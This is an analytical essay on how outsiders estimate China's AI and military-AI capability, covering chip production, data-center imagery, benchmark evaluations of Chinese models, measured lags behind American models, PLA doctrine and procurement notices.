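How widely a military uses AI could matter more than whether it has the best model. Suppose the best American model saves a military logistics planner 40 percent of his time, while a slightly older Chinese model saves 30 percent. If one in ten American planners and four in ten Chinese planners use their country's model, the United States saves 4 percent of its planners' time and China saves 12 percent. The American military could catch up without a better model by getting three in ten of its planners to use the one it has. These numbers are invented,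 and Ding's view of China implies that the real adoption rates may favor the United States. To find out, an analyst would have to look at training, networks and daily use inside both militaries.

Ding's historical cases unfolded over decades and concern economic growth more than battles. AI may spread faster, since a new model can run on computers an army already has. Some military uses also require very little adoption. One skilled team with a strong model could break into many networks, so an attacker's average level of adoption would be almost useless for judging the danger. Defenders, however, have to repair software in thousands of companies, hospitals and government offices. A net assessment of cyber conflict would therefore have to measure how widely AI has spread among American defenders, which no estimate of Chinese strength includes.

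## How a rival's AI capability is estimated from chips, compute, talent and models

Before analysts can judge how Chinese AI would fare against American defenses, they need a gross estimate of what it can do. Any official American estimate is secret, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, expresses only the hope that Washington keeps a credible one. Public researchers instead count chips, photograph data centers, trace researchers' careers and test the models that Chinese companies release. A chip or a test score isn't yet a capability in the Joint Chiefs' sense, so analysts must make several assumptions to judge from each indicator what China could do.

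### Huawei's chip output

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch expects Nvidia, the American market leader, to produce 5.9 million.

Epoch built the 2026 figure from supplies of memory. An AI chip needs fast memory to feed it data, and the fastest kind, high-bandwidth memory, is what Huawei finds hardest to get. So Epoch asked how many chips each source of memory could support:

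| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The total matches a press report of what Huawei expects to ship, which gives it some support. But the largest row also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so the two figures may not be independent. About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch assumes the stockpile of that memory will run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Projecting forward from one year's near doubling of production would miss this limit.

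To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the figure reaches only 6 percent.

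Peak speed overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers get less out of them and prefer Western chips for training. The Chinese company Meituan says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If that is true, the software problem makes training large models on Chinese chips harder but doesn't prevent it.

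Peak speed can also understate how well Huawei's chips run finished models. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast on paper as Huawei's Ascend 950, but running a model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory. Epoch AI thinks the two may be level on memory speed per dollar, if the Huawei chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's about $40,000. The 4 percent figure should therefore reassure a planner more about China's ability to train the next frontier model than about its ability to run many copies of a model it already has.

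### Smuggled, imported and rented chips

Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Smuggling is the hardest part of this supply to estimate because successful smuggling leaves no sales record. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China produced, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. This estimate leaves out finished Nvidia chips that are smuggled.

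Legal chip imports could matter more than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that if Washington allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An American licensing decision could therefore make an estimate of Huawei's production almost irrelevant.

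Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei will produce this year. Satellite photographs of China wouldn't show these chips, and ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know what Chinese customers do with compute unless it requires providers to identify them. A model trained on rented chips would keep working after the lease ended, although a planner might treat the chips themselves as a weak capability because the United States could cut them off in a crisis.

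### The Horinger data center

In November 2026, Epoch used cooling units to estimate the size of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof give a rough measure of how much power the computers inside can use.

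The site has three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, so the researchers excluded it as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The four finished buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To decide which were running, the researchers looked for water vapor above the towers and for the colored smears that spinning fans produce in the images. They found such signs at three of the four buildings.

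Epoch AI had to guess which chips were inside Huawei's Horinger data center. Its *Huawei Horinger* assumes that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, and that about 76 percent of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the district. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

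The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of the figure for Colossus 2 if that figure is exact. Most of this uncertainty would remain even with sharper photographs, because they can't show what is under the roof.

The 7 percent is also a poor guide to China's total. Horinger held only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and the researchers think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An official describing the American lead can therefore choose among three ratios from the same research group: 7 to 1 by country, 14 to 1 by largest site and about 26 to 1 by the output of the two chip companies.

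A small share also doesn't mean that China can't train a frontier model. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that this takes tens of thousands of chips. Horinger has more than that, although its chips are slower. The gap in compute probably limits how many large experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve more than it limits whether they can attempt a large training run.

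Photographs give early warning. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years to go from a shell to full operation, much as Soviet missile sites did. Epoch doesn't expect the one now under construction to open until early 2028.

### How cautious estimates compound

Training depends on usable compute, which is the product of four factors: the number of chips, the speed of each, utilization (the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice), and the share of the chips that developers give to frontier training. Analysts can estimate the number and speed of the chips reasonably well, but their figures for utilization and the share given to frontier training are mostly guesses.

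Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a planner wants a cautious figure for a rival and sets every factor at its 90th percentile, a level with only a 10 percent chance of being too low. Each 90th percentile is 1.5 times the middle estimate:

| Factor | Middle estimate | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Speed, in H100-equivalents | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Utilization | 40% | 60% |
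| Share given to frontier training | 20% | 30% |
| Usable training compute, in H100-equivalents | 48,000 | 243,000 |

If the four factors are independent, the planner's figure of 243,000 has about a one in 200 chance of being too low, though he may think the chance is 10 percent. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. Suppose each logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Each 90th percentile lies 1.28s above the middle, so four of them add up to 5.13s. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum is only 2s. The planner's figure is therefore 2.56 standard deviations above the middle, at about the 99.5th percentile. The true 90th percentile is 108,000, less than half his figure.

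One office might supply a cautious chip count and another a cautious guess at utilization, and whoever multiplied them would get an extreme result even though nobody had exaggerated. This is a less visible form of the double counting that Garthoff complained about.

The result depends on the four errors being independent. If they always moved together, 243,000 would be a true 90th percentile. But some real errors tend to move in opposite directions. Huawei made the silicon in its newest chip smaller, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, which yields more chips but makes each one slower. This makes a rival with both the most chips and the fastest ones even less likely than the calculation implies.

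In this example, even if satellites established that the number of chips was exactly 1,000,000, the true 90th percentile would fall only from 108,000 to about 97,000, because the other three factors would be just as uncertain.

### Researchers

Analysts can also study the people who build the models. In a 2025 study for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the education and employment of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

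The study is most useful for judging how durable a capability is. If DeepSeek had depended on people trained in America, visa rules might have slowed it, but a largely domestic workforce is much harder for the US government to affect. The study is much less useful for judging what a rival can do now, because authors' careers only show where skill came from, a company decides whose names go on its papers, and engineers on secret military projects may not publish at all.

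Some newer evidence suggests that the talent isn't confined to one company. CAISI, an American government testing center, examined Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and concluded that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models near the frontier. But this is evidence of talent only by inference from the models, so an analyst who has already counted the models shouldn't count it separately.

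### Tests of released models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI's tasks include assessing the capabilities of what it calls "adversary AI systems". Because Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, CAISI's staff can download a rival's models and examine them on their own computers, a kind of direct access that Cold War analysts rarely had.

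CAISI gives many models the same tasks in areas such as cybersecurity, programming, science and mathematics. It then treats the models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities into points, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, gave the Chinese model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had been level with American models only two months old.

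V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on high school mathematics contests. But on a test that CAISI had never published, in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Private tests are usually better evidence of general ability, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests and the answers can leak into its training data.

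CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cybersecurity. Its mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underrated the model.

CAISI also left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards on. Refusals can make a model look less capable than it would be with its safeguards removed, but they probably had little effect here, since the model refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's safeguard test.

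CAISI's parent department, Commerce, promotes American technology, so it gains when a Chinese model is rated as weak. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The US Air Force had the opposite interest, since it gained from high estimates of the Soviet missile force. CAISI reduced the risk of bias in the V4 Pro evaluation by committing to its tests before it saw the results.

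*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defense contractor Booz Allen, argues by contrast that testing a model by itself understates the danger, because attackers will combine it with other tools and let it act on its own. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarm about cyberattacks, but the argument is sound. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by working backward from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. That result is much closer to a capability in the Joint Chiefs' sense than any index score is.

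### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Officials often reduce all this to one number, the months by which China trails. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind closed models. The first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi's score on a general index had come out 93 days earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, estimated a lag of six to seven months using Epoch's cybersecurity index and GLM-5.3. On Epoch's general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

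Part of the difference comes from what each test measures. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, was 95 days behind at its release on Raschka's general measure. But in July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested its cyber skills. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Task length also matters. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks.

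Comparing measures of the same model removes some of the confusion. The index figures below come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Lag on the general index | Lag on government tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | About 6 months overall and 4 in cyber (CAISI); 4 to 7 in cyber (UK AISI) |

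Private tests probably account for much of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months on public ones.

The measured lag also depends on the date, and it will nearly always look shorter on the day of a release than just before the next one. When Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag on Raschka's measure was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

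Developers also release models some time after finishing them. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company holds a model back for four months and a Chinese company for one, a measured lag of three months means the real lag is six.

Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, so they don't directly measure the gap between China and the United States. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, an American model, was about six months behind, and a Chinese company could have a better model that it keeps closed. Measuring the lag at the frontier also leaves out other kinds of progress. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing's priorities and limits on industry have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. One may be price, since V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model in five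 of CAISI's seven comparisons. A military that wanted many adequate models might care more about price than about the frontier.

None of these measurements predicts the future lag. In November, the US government and American developers moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models' outputs, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might grow to as much as nine months. K3.1 Pro came out too early to test this forecast.

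For deciding how quickly American networks need repairs, the lag of four to seven months from the cyber tests is a better guide than the worst-case figure of about two months, which comes from the kind of test that developers can most easily prepare for. Preparing for a four-month lag is an ordinary precaution.

### What outsiders can't observe

American analysts get much of their best evidence from openly released Chinese models, which Chinese companies could stop releasing at any time. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee describe open release as a strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and believe that Beijing has begun to profit from it. If developers kept their best models closed to earn more from them, the measured open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese AI had not slowed.

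Better algorithms are also hard to observe. If engineers at Horinger found a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 162,000, with no new buildings or cross-border chip shipments for outsiders to detect. Outsiders usually learn of such an advance when a company publishes it or releases a model that seems too good for its hardware.

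Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can have a similar effect. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If so, a Chinese model's score partly reflects access to American systems. An analyst who treats that score as evidence of independent research will overestimate how well China would do without that access.

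Military fine-tuning, meaning further training on an armed force's own data, may be the hardest to detect. It can take far less compute than building a model, so a few servers inside a secure building could be enough. CAISI tests models as developers release them, but an army might have either a version that is much better at one task, such as finding targets in radar images, or a poorly adapted copy of last year's model. The PLA's purchase notices and journals offer some clues about how it uses these models, but public benchmarks can't show which kind of version it has.

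### DeepSeek's R1 as a case of surprise

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model only the previous September. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers would need so many expensive chips.

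The speed of the change helps explain the shock. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek's V3 had only matched an American model nearly ten months old in December 2024. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, by Raschka's measure. The two indexes differ, so the exact drop is uncertain, but the lag seemed to have fallen by about half within a month. China's stock of chips had hardly changed. DeepSeek had trained V3 further, rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer could check.

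Analysts could not have predicted this from chip counts, and projecting the old lag forward would have misled them. But there was other evidence. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November, and its December paper on V3 described training on about 2,000 Nvidia chips of a type made to comply with American export rules. Investors and much of the public were plainly surprised. We don't know whether American intelligence agencies were, because their estimates from that period remain secret.

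Some of the reaction then overstated China's progress. Many people repeated DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million as the cost of building its model, but it covered only V3's final training run at an assumed rental price and left out earlier research and failed experiments. R1 did not mean that China was about to catch up, just as Sputnik had not meant hundreds of Soviet missiles. *How far behind are open models?* later found that the gap had been smallest around R1's release. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

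## Chinese military writings on AI and how the United States reads them

Tests of Chinese models show what the models can do, but almost nothing about how the PLA uses them. American analysts try to learn this from PLA procurement notices and Chinese officers' writings on AI, though it is easy to read too much into either.

### What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists describe military modernization as three overlapping processes. Mechanization gives an army tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatization links them through sensors and data networks. Intelligentization builds AI into weapons, staff work and command decisions, which produces what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare. Xi told the Communist Party's congress in October 2017 to speed up intelligentization. The Department of War quotes the PLA's goal for 2027 as accelerating the "integrated development" of all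 three processes.

The Chinese government's 2019 defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that war was becoming informationized and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It also said that mechanization was unfinished, that a rival's technology might take China by surprise, and that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

A year later, China's National Defense University revised *Science of Military Strategy*, its textbook for senior officers, and added material on intelligentized warfare. The addition is good evidence that the PLA wants its future generals to think about the subject, but much weaker evidence that any unit can fight this way.

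Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for people to follow and commanders have to leave more decisions to machines. Liu Guozhi, then head of the military's science and technology commission, expected AI to change how forces organize, equip themselves and fight. In 2022 Li Minghai of the National Defense University argued that the main battlefield of intelligentized war was becoming the "cognitive domain", meaning what people perceive and believe. The American analyst Elsa Kania brought many of the early writings to Western readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017).

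Between them, Chinese military writers want AI to find targets, steer groups of drones, run wargames, shape opinion and advise commanders. Advice for commanders is meant to address a weakness that the PLA discusses openly. Its newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Software that suggests sound plans appeals to an army that doubts its officers, but those officers may also be the least able to notice its mistakes.

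### Doctrine, aspiration and debate

These texts carry very different weight. The table sorts the main kinds by how far they bind the PLA.

| Text | Status | What outsiders can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Military strategic guidelines | Top-level strategy, set by the Central Military Commission | Little directly, because the text is secret |
| *Joint Operations Outline (Trial)*, 2020 | Doctrine that governs operations and training | Mostly what Chinese commentators write about it |
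| 2019 white paper | Official policy, written partly for foreigners | What the government wants others to believe, and some real priorities |
| *Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 | Textbook | What senior officers study |
| Articles by named officers | Debate | Ideas in circulation, including some that go nowhere |
| Procurement notices | Requests to buy | What a unit wants and doesn't yet have |

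Multi-domain precision warfare, which the PLA has called its core operational concept since 2021, ranks between the guidelines and the doctrine. According to the Department of War, the concept calls for connecting sensors and forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and using AI and big data to find weak points in how the American military fights. It is meant to guide future doctrine and purchases, so it is more authoritative than an officer's article, but it still describes a force the PLA intends to build.

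American readers can find dozens of articles about robot swarms but can't read the guidelines, which matter most. The officers who publish most freely also have reason to be imaginative. Readers who rely on the available texts will therefore tend to overestimate how committed the PLA is to AI.

American readers have previously mistaken a contribution to Chinese military debate for a plan. In 1999 two Chinese air force colonels published *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book about how a weaker country might use finance, computer networks and other unconventional means against a stronger one. A publisher in Panama added the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America* to a 2002 English edition, although nobody had adopted the book as a plan.

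A planner can also make the opposite mistake of waiting for doctrine and missing the warning in the debate. Officers can argue about an idea for years and then adopt it. Intelligentization itself appeared in articles before Xi put it into the party's program.

### How the Pentagon describes Chinese military AI

The Pentagon released the 25th edition of its annual China report on December 23, 2025, and seems not to have published a 2026 edition by December 5, 2026. The 2025 report had a gentler tone than its predecessors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that it gave prominence to President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations, whereas recent editions had stressed the challenge of China's buildup. Its military findings changed less. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarized them as showing that the PLA keeps advancing toward its 2027 goals despite extensive purges.

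The Department of War's report uses American intelligence agencies' standard terms for probability, in which "likely" and "probably" both mean a chance of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 percent or more. The verbs that follow these terms matter more than the terms themselves. For example, the department writes that the PLA is "almost certainly working to" improve its wargames with AI, which expresses near-certainty about the effort but doesn't estimate whether it has succeeded.

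The Pentagon report's passages on language models are similarly careful. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes three steps in the report's argument. According to the report, Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American models in 2024. It describes such models as useful for military tasks like writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. It also states that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which steers civilian technology toward the armed forces, gives the PLA "an opportunity" to build the advances into its systems.

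The first step is about Chinese industry, the second about the technology in general, and only the third is about the PLA. None of them is a capability in the Joint Chiefs' sense, because the PLA may not have taken the opportunity it has. But a hurried reader will probably conclude that the PLA uses language models for all three kinds of work.

The authors are less careful about the war they consider most important. They explain that the PLA's published goals require it to be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" by 2027, which likely refers to a conflict over Taiwan with American involvement. In the executive summary, however, they drop the word "likely" and present the requirement as a forecast, writing that China "expects" to be able to win such a war before 2028. An army that must be able to do something by a deadline doesn't necessarily expect to meet it, and later in the report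 the authors judge that China's leaders are probably still unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

### What the intelligence agencies changed

The intelligence agencies publish their own assessment each year through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the 2025 edition, Dawn reported, they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, and that the PLA likely planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate real people and support network attacks.

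In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and repeated the 2030 aim, this time without a probability word. In the AI section, the agencies credited China with spreading AI "at scale" through its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships, but they discussed military uses such as targeting only in general terms and made no specific judgment about the PLA. They may have changed their minds, but they may equally have shortened the section or kept the details for the classified version, so the missing sentence isn't evidence that the PLA has given up on language models.

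The interpretation of the 2030 aim also depends on how one word is translated. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's *zhuyao* center of AI innovation by 2030, and *zhuyao* can mean either "main" or "major". Only "main" would require another country to lose first place. The plan also called for world-leading theory and technology, so the American reading is plausible. But the 2026 assessment presents "displace" as China's stated purpose, when it is an inference.

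On Taiwan, the agencies judged that the PLA was probably making "steady but uneven" progress and that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. This is consistent with the Pentagon's summary, which described an ability China wants, because a government can want an army ready by a certain date without intending to use it then.

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill introduced in August, would require a report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days and then annually for three years. Readers could compare the wording from year to year, as historians now can with the Cold War estimates. The reports would be more useful if they had to list separately what the PLA has written, bought, tested and put into service.

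### What PLA units try to buy

Procurement notices are better evidence than theoretical writings, because a unit that writes one has to commit money and describe what it needs. CSET has done the most systematic work on them. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that PLA units and state defense companies had awarded in 2020. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles, and few were for command and control, the use that most interests the theorists. Of the 273 suppliers the researchers identified, only 22 (8 percent) were subject to American export controls or sanctions.

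CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) analyzes 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but universities and newer private firms also won many contracts. This supports the Pentagon's claim that military-civil fusion gives the PLA access to civilian AI. The total is about eight times the earlier study's, but purchases didn't necessarily grow that much, since the studies covered different periods and counted different things. Both studies also leave out secret contracts, which probably include some of the most important ones.

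In November 2026 two House committees published a smaller set of notices that name particular models. IANS described five:

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which the unit could adapt | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models to write software and build AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
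| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 10, 2026 | A model to support attacks on a cyber training range | DeepSeek |

Much of this resembles what any large organization would do with a chatbot. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Qwen for customer support. An analyst therefore learns much more from a notice's request for "intelligent penetration" than from its mention of Qwen. The requirement to work without the internet is also informative, because the PLA can run open-weight models on isolated networks, where their developers and American intelligence would have trouble seeing how it uses them.

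The House Homeland Security Committee says the inquiry examined why American companies adopt Chinese models. It drew on company documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the software firm Anysphere, as well as classified briefings and closed roundtables with officials and researchers. The headline of the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes American companies becoming "addicted" to Chinese models. The committees were not trying to measure the PLA's use of AI. Five notices that investigators selected for such a purpose can prove that the PLA is interested in these models, but not what share of its units use them or whether that share is growing.

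The committees also reported that people associated with the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The visitors' bureau works on signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence, a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, and "moderate" means plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a higher level. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and the visitors could have been customers, partners or inspectors.

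### From a notice to a capability

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the unit behind the cyber range notice gets the system it asked for, a 70 percent chance that the system then works on the range, and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that it also works against a well-defended American network. An analyst could attach "probably" to each step, but the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which is "unlikely" under the intelligence standard. Readers who see "probably" at each step can come to believe that the final outcome is likely, even though the analyst would rate it as less likely than not.

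A planner might still act on the 34 percent. With the nine-to-one costs in the earlier insurance example, the threshold for acting was 10 percent, so repairing software would easily be worthwhile. The analyst only has to avoid saying that the PLA already has the capability.

Some evidence from outside China bears on the second and third steps. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese-made, open-source tool for testing network security, which ran on a DeepSeek model. If so, tools of roughly this kind already work against some real targets. The reports don't link the PLA to the attack, and a bank's defenses may be quite different from a military network's. But the attack should raise an analyst's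 estimate of what a competent PLA unit could do with the same model.

### Military researchers who learn from American models

Chinese military researchers also publish technical papers, which reveal methods that officers' essays leave out. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that the researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese AI systems intended to improve the country's defense capabilities (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

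Papers and patents are evidence of research, but a good deal of military research never reaches a unit. Researchers have to describe what they did in a paper, so papers are more reliable than speeches about methods. The finding supports two different conclusions about Chinese strength. American companies have been unintentionally helping the PLA's researchers, which makes Chinese systems better than they would otherwise be. The researchers also thought American outputs were worth copying, which suggests that the domestic alternatives were worse or more expensive for the purpose.

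### The obstacles that Chinese experts describe

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, examines the PLA's doubts through dozens of Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022. The writers, who included officers, defense industry researchers and academics, saw several barriers to intelligentized warfare, and many thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

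One barrier was a lack of data. A system that recognizes enemy ships or recommends a maneuver has to learn from examples, and an army without recent combat has few. Exercises can supply some, but if a PLA unit always practices against an opponent who behaves as its officers expect, the software will learn those expectations. The PLA's professional "blue forces", which imitate American equipment, organization and tactics, are partly a remedy for this, but their usefulness depends on how well Chinese officers understand the American military.

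The writers also worried about sensors, secure networks and common technical standards, without which one service's system can't use another's data. Testing was also difficult. Engineers can test a missile by firing it at a target, but an AI adviser might do well in a thousand simulated battles and fail in the first real one because the enemy did something new. That uncertainty adds to the problem of trust. A commander who can't tell why a system recommends an attack may ignore good advice, or follow bad advice because his superiors favor the machine. The PLA newspaper's repeated assurances about human commanders, which Lim counted, may be meant as much for officers with such doubts as for foreigners.

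The articles predate most of the recent progress in language models, so some of the barriers they describe have probably fallen. A modern model can write code, sort documents and translate intercepted messages with little special training. One earlier complaint was that the PLA lacked people who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda. The Pentagon's 2024 report treated generative AI as a potential solution, according to DefenseScoop. Better models do much less to address the lack of combat data or commanders' distrust.

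Corruption adds a problem that technical journals would be slow to report. The Department of War reports that He Weidong, then one of the PLA's most senior generals, complained in March 2024 about poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership. Investigators apparently detained him a year later. If PLA units misreport whether missile silo lids work, they can also misreport whether an AI system works, and a faulty AI system is harder to detect. American analysts who count the purchase of such a system as a working capability will then overestimate the PLA, and so will the PLA's own leaders.

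Under the capabilities doctrine, American planners should not be reassured by these complaints. The Chinese writers were listing obstacles in order to remove them, so the complaints are good evidence of the PLA's weaknesses at the time of writing but a poor guide to its weaknesses in 2030. The writers may also have been seeking funding, which would have given them a reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

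### How Chinese analysts see American military AI

Chinese interest in military AI began largely as a response to foreign progress. According to Kania, PLA thinkers tracked the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 program that sought a new military advantage from robotics and AI. After AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the PLA held seminars on what the result meant for war. Because Go is a game of strategy, officers took the match as a hint that a machine might one day plan better than a general. This went beyond what the match showed, because in Go both players see the whole board and the rules never change.

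The 2019 white paper accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and organization. The Department of War interprets more recent PLA writings as showing "significant anxiety" about American efforts to compete with China. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes Beijing as deeply suspicious of American intentions. It also judges that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, because it could make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. These American accounts of Chinese opinion depend on uncertain readings of texts, but they are consistent with what Chinese officials say in public.

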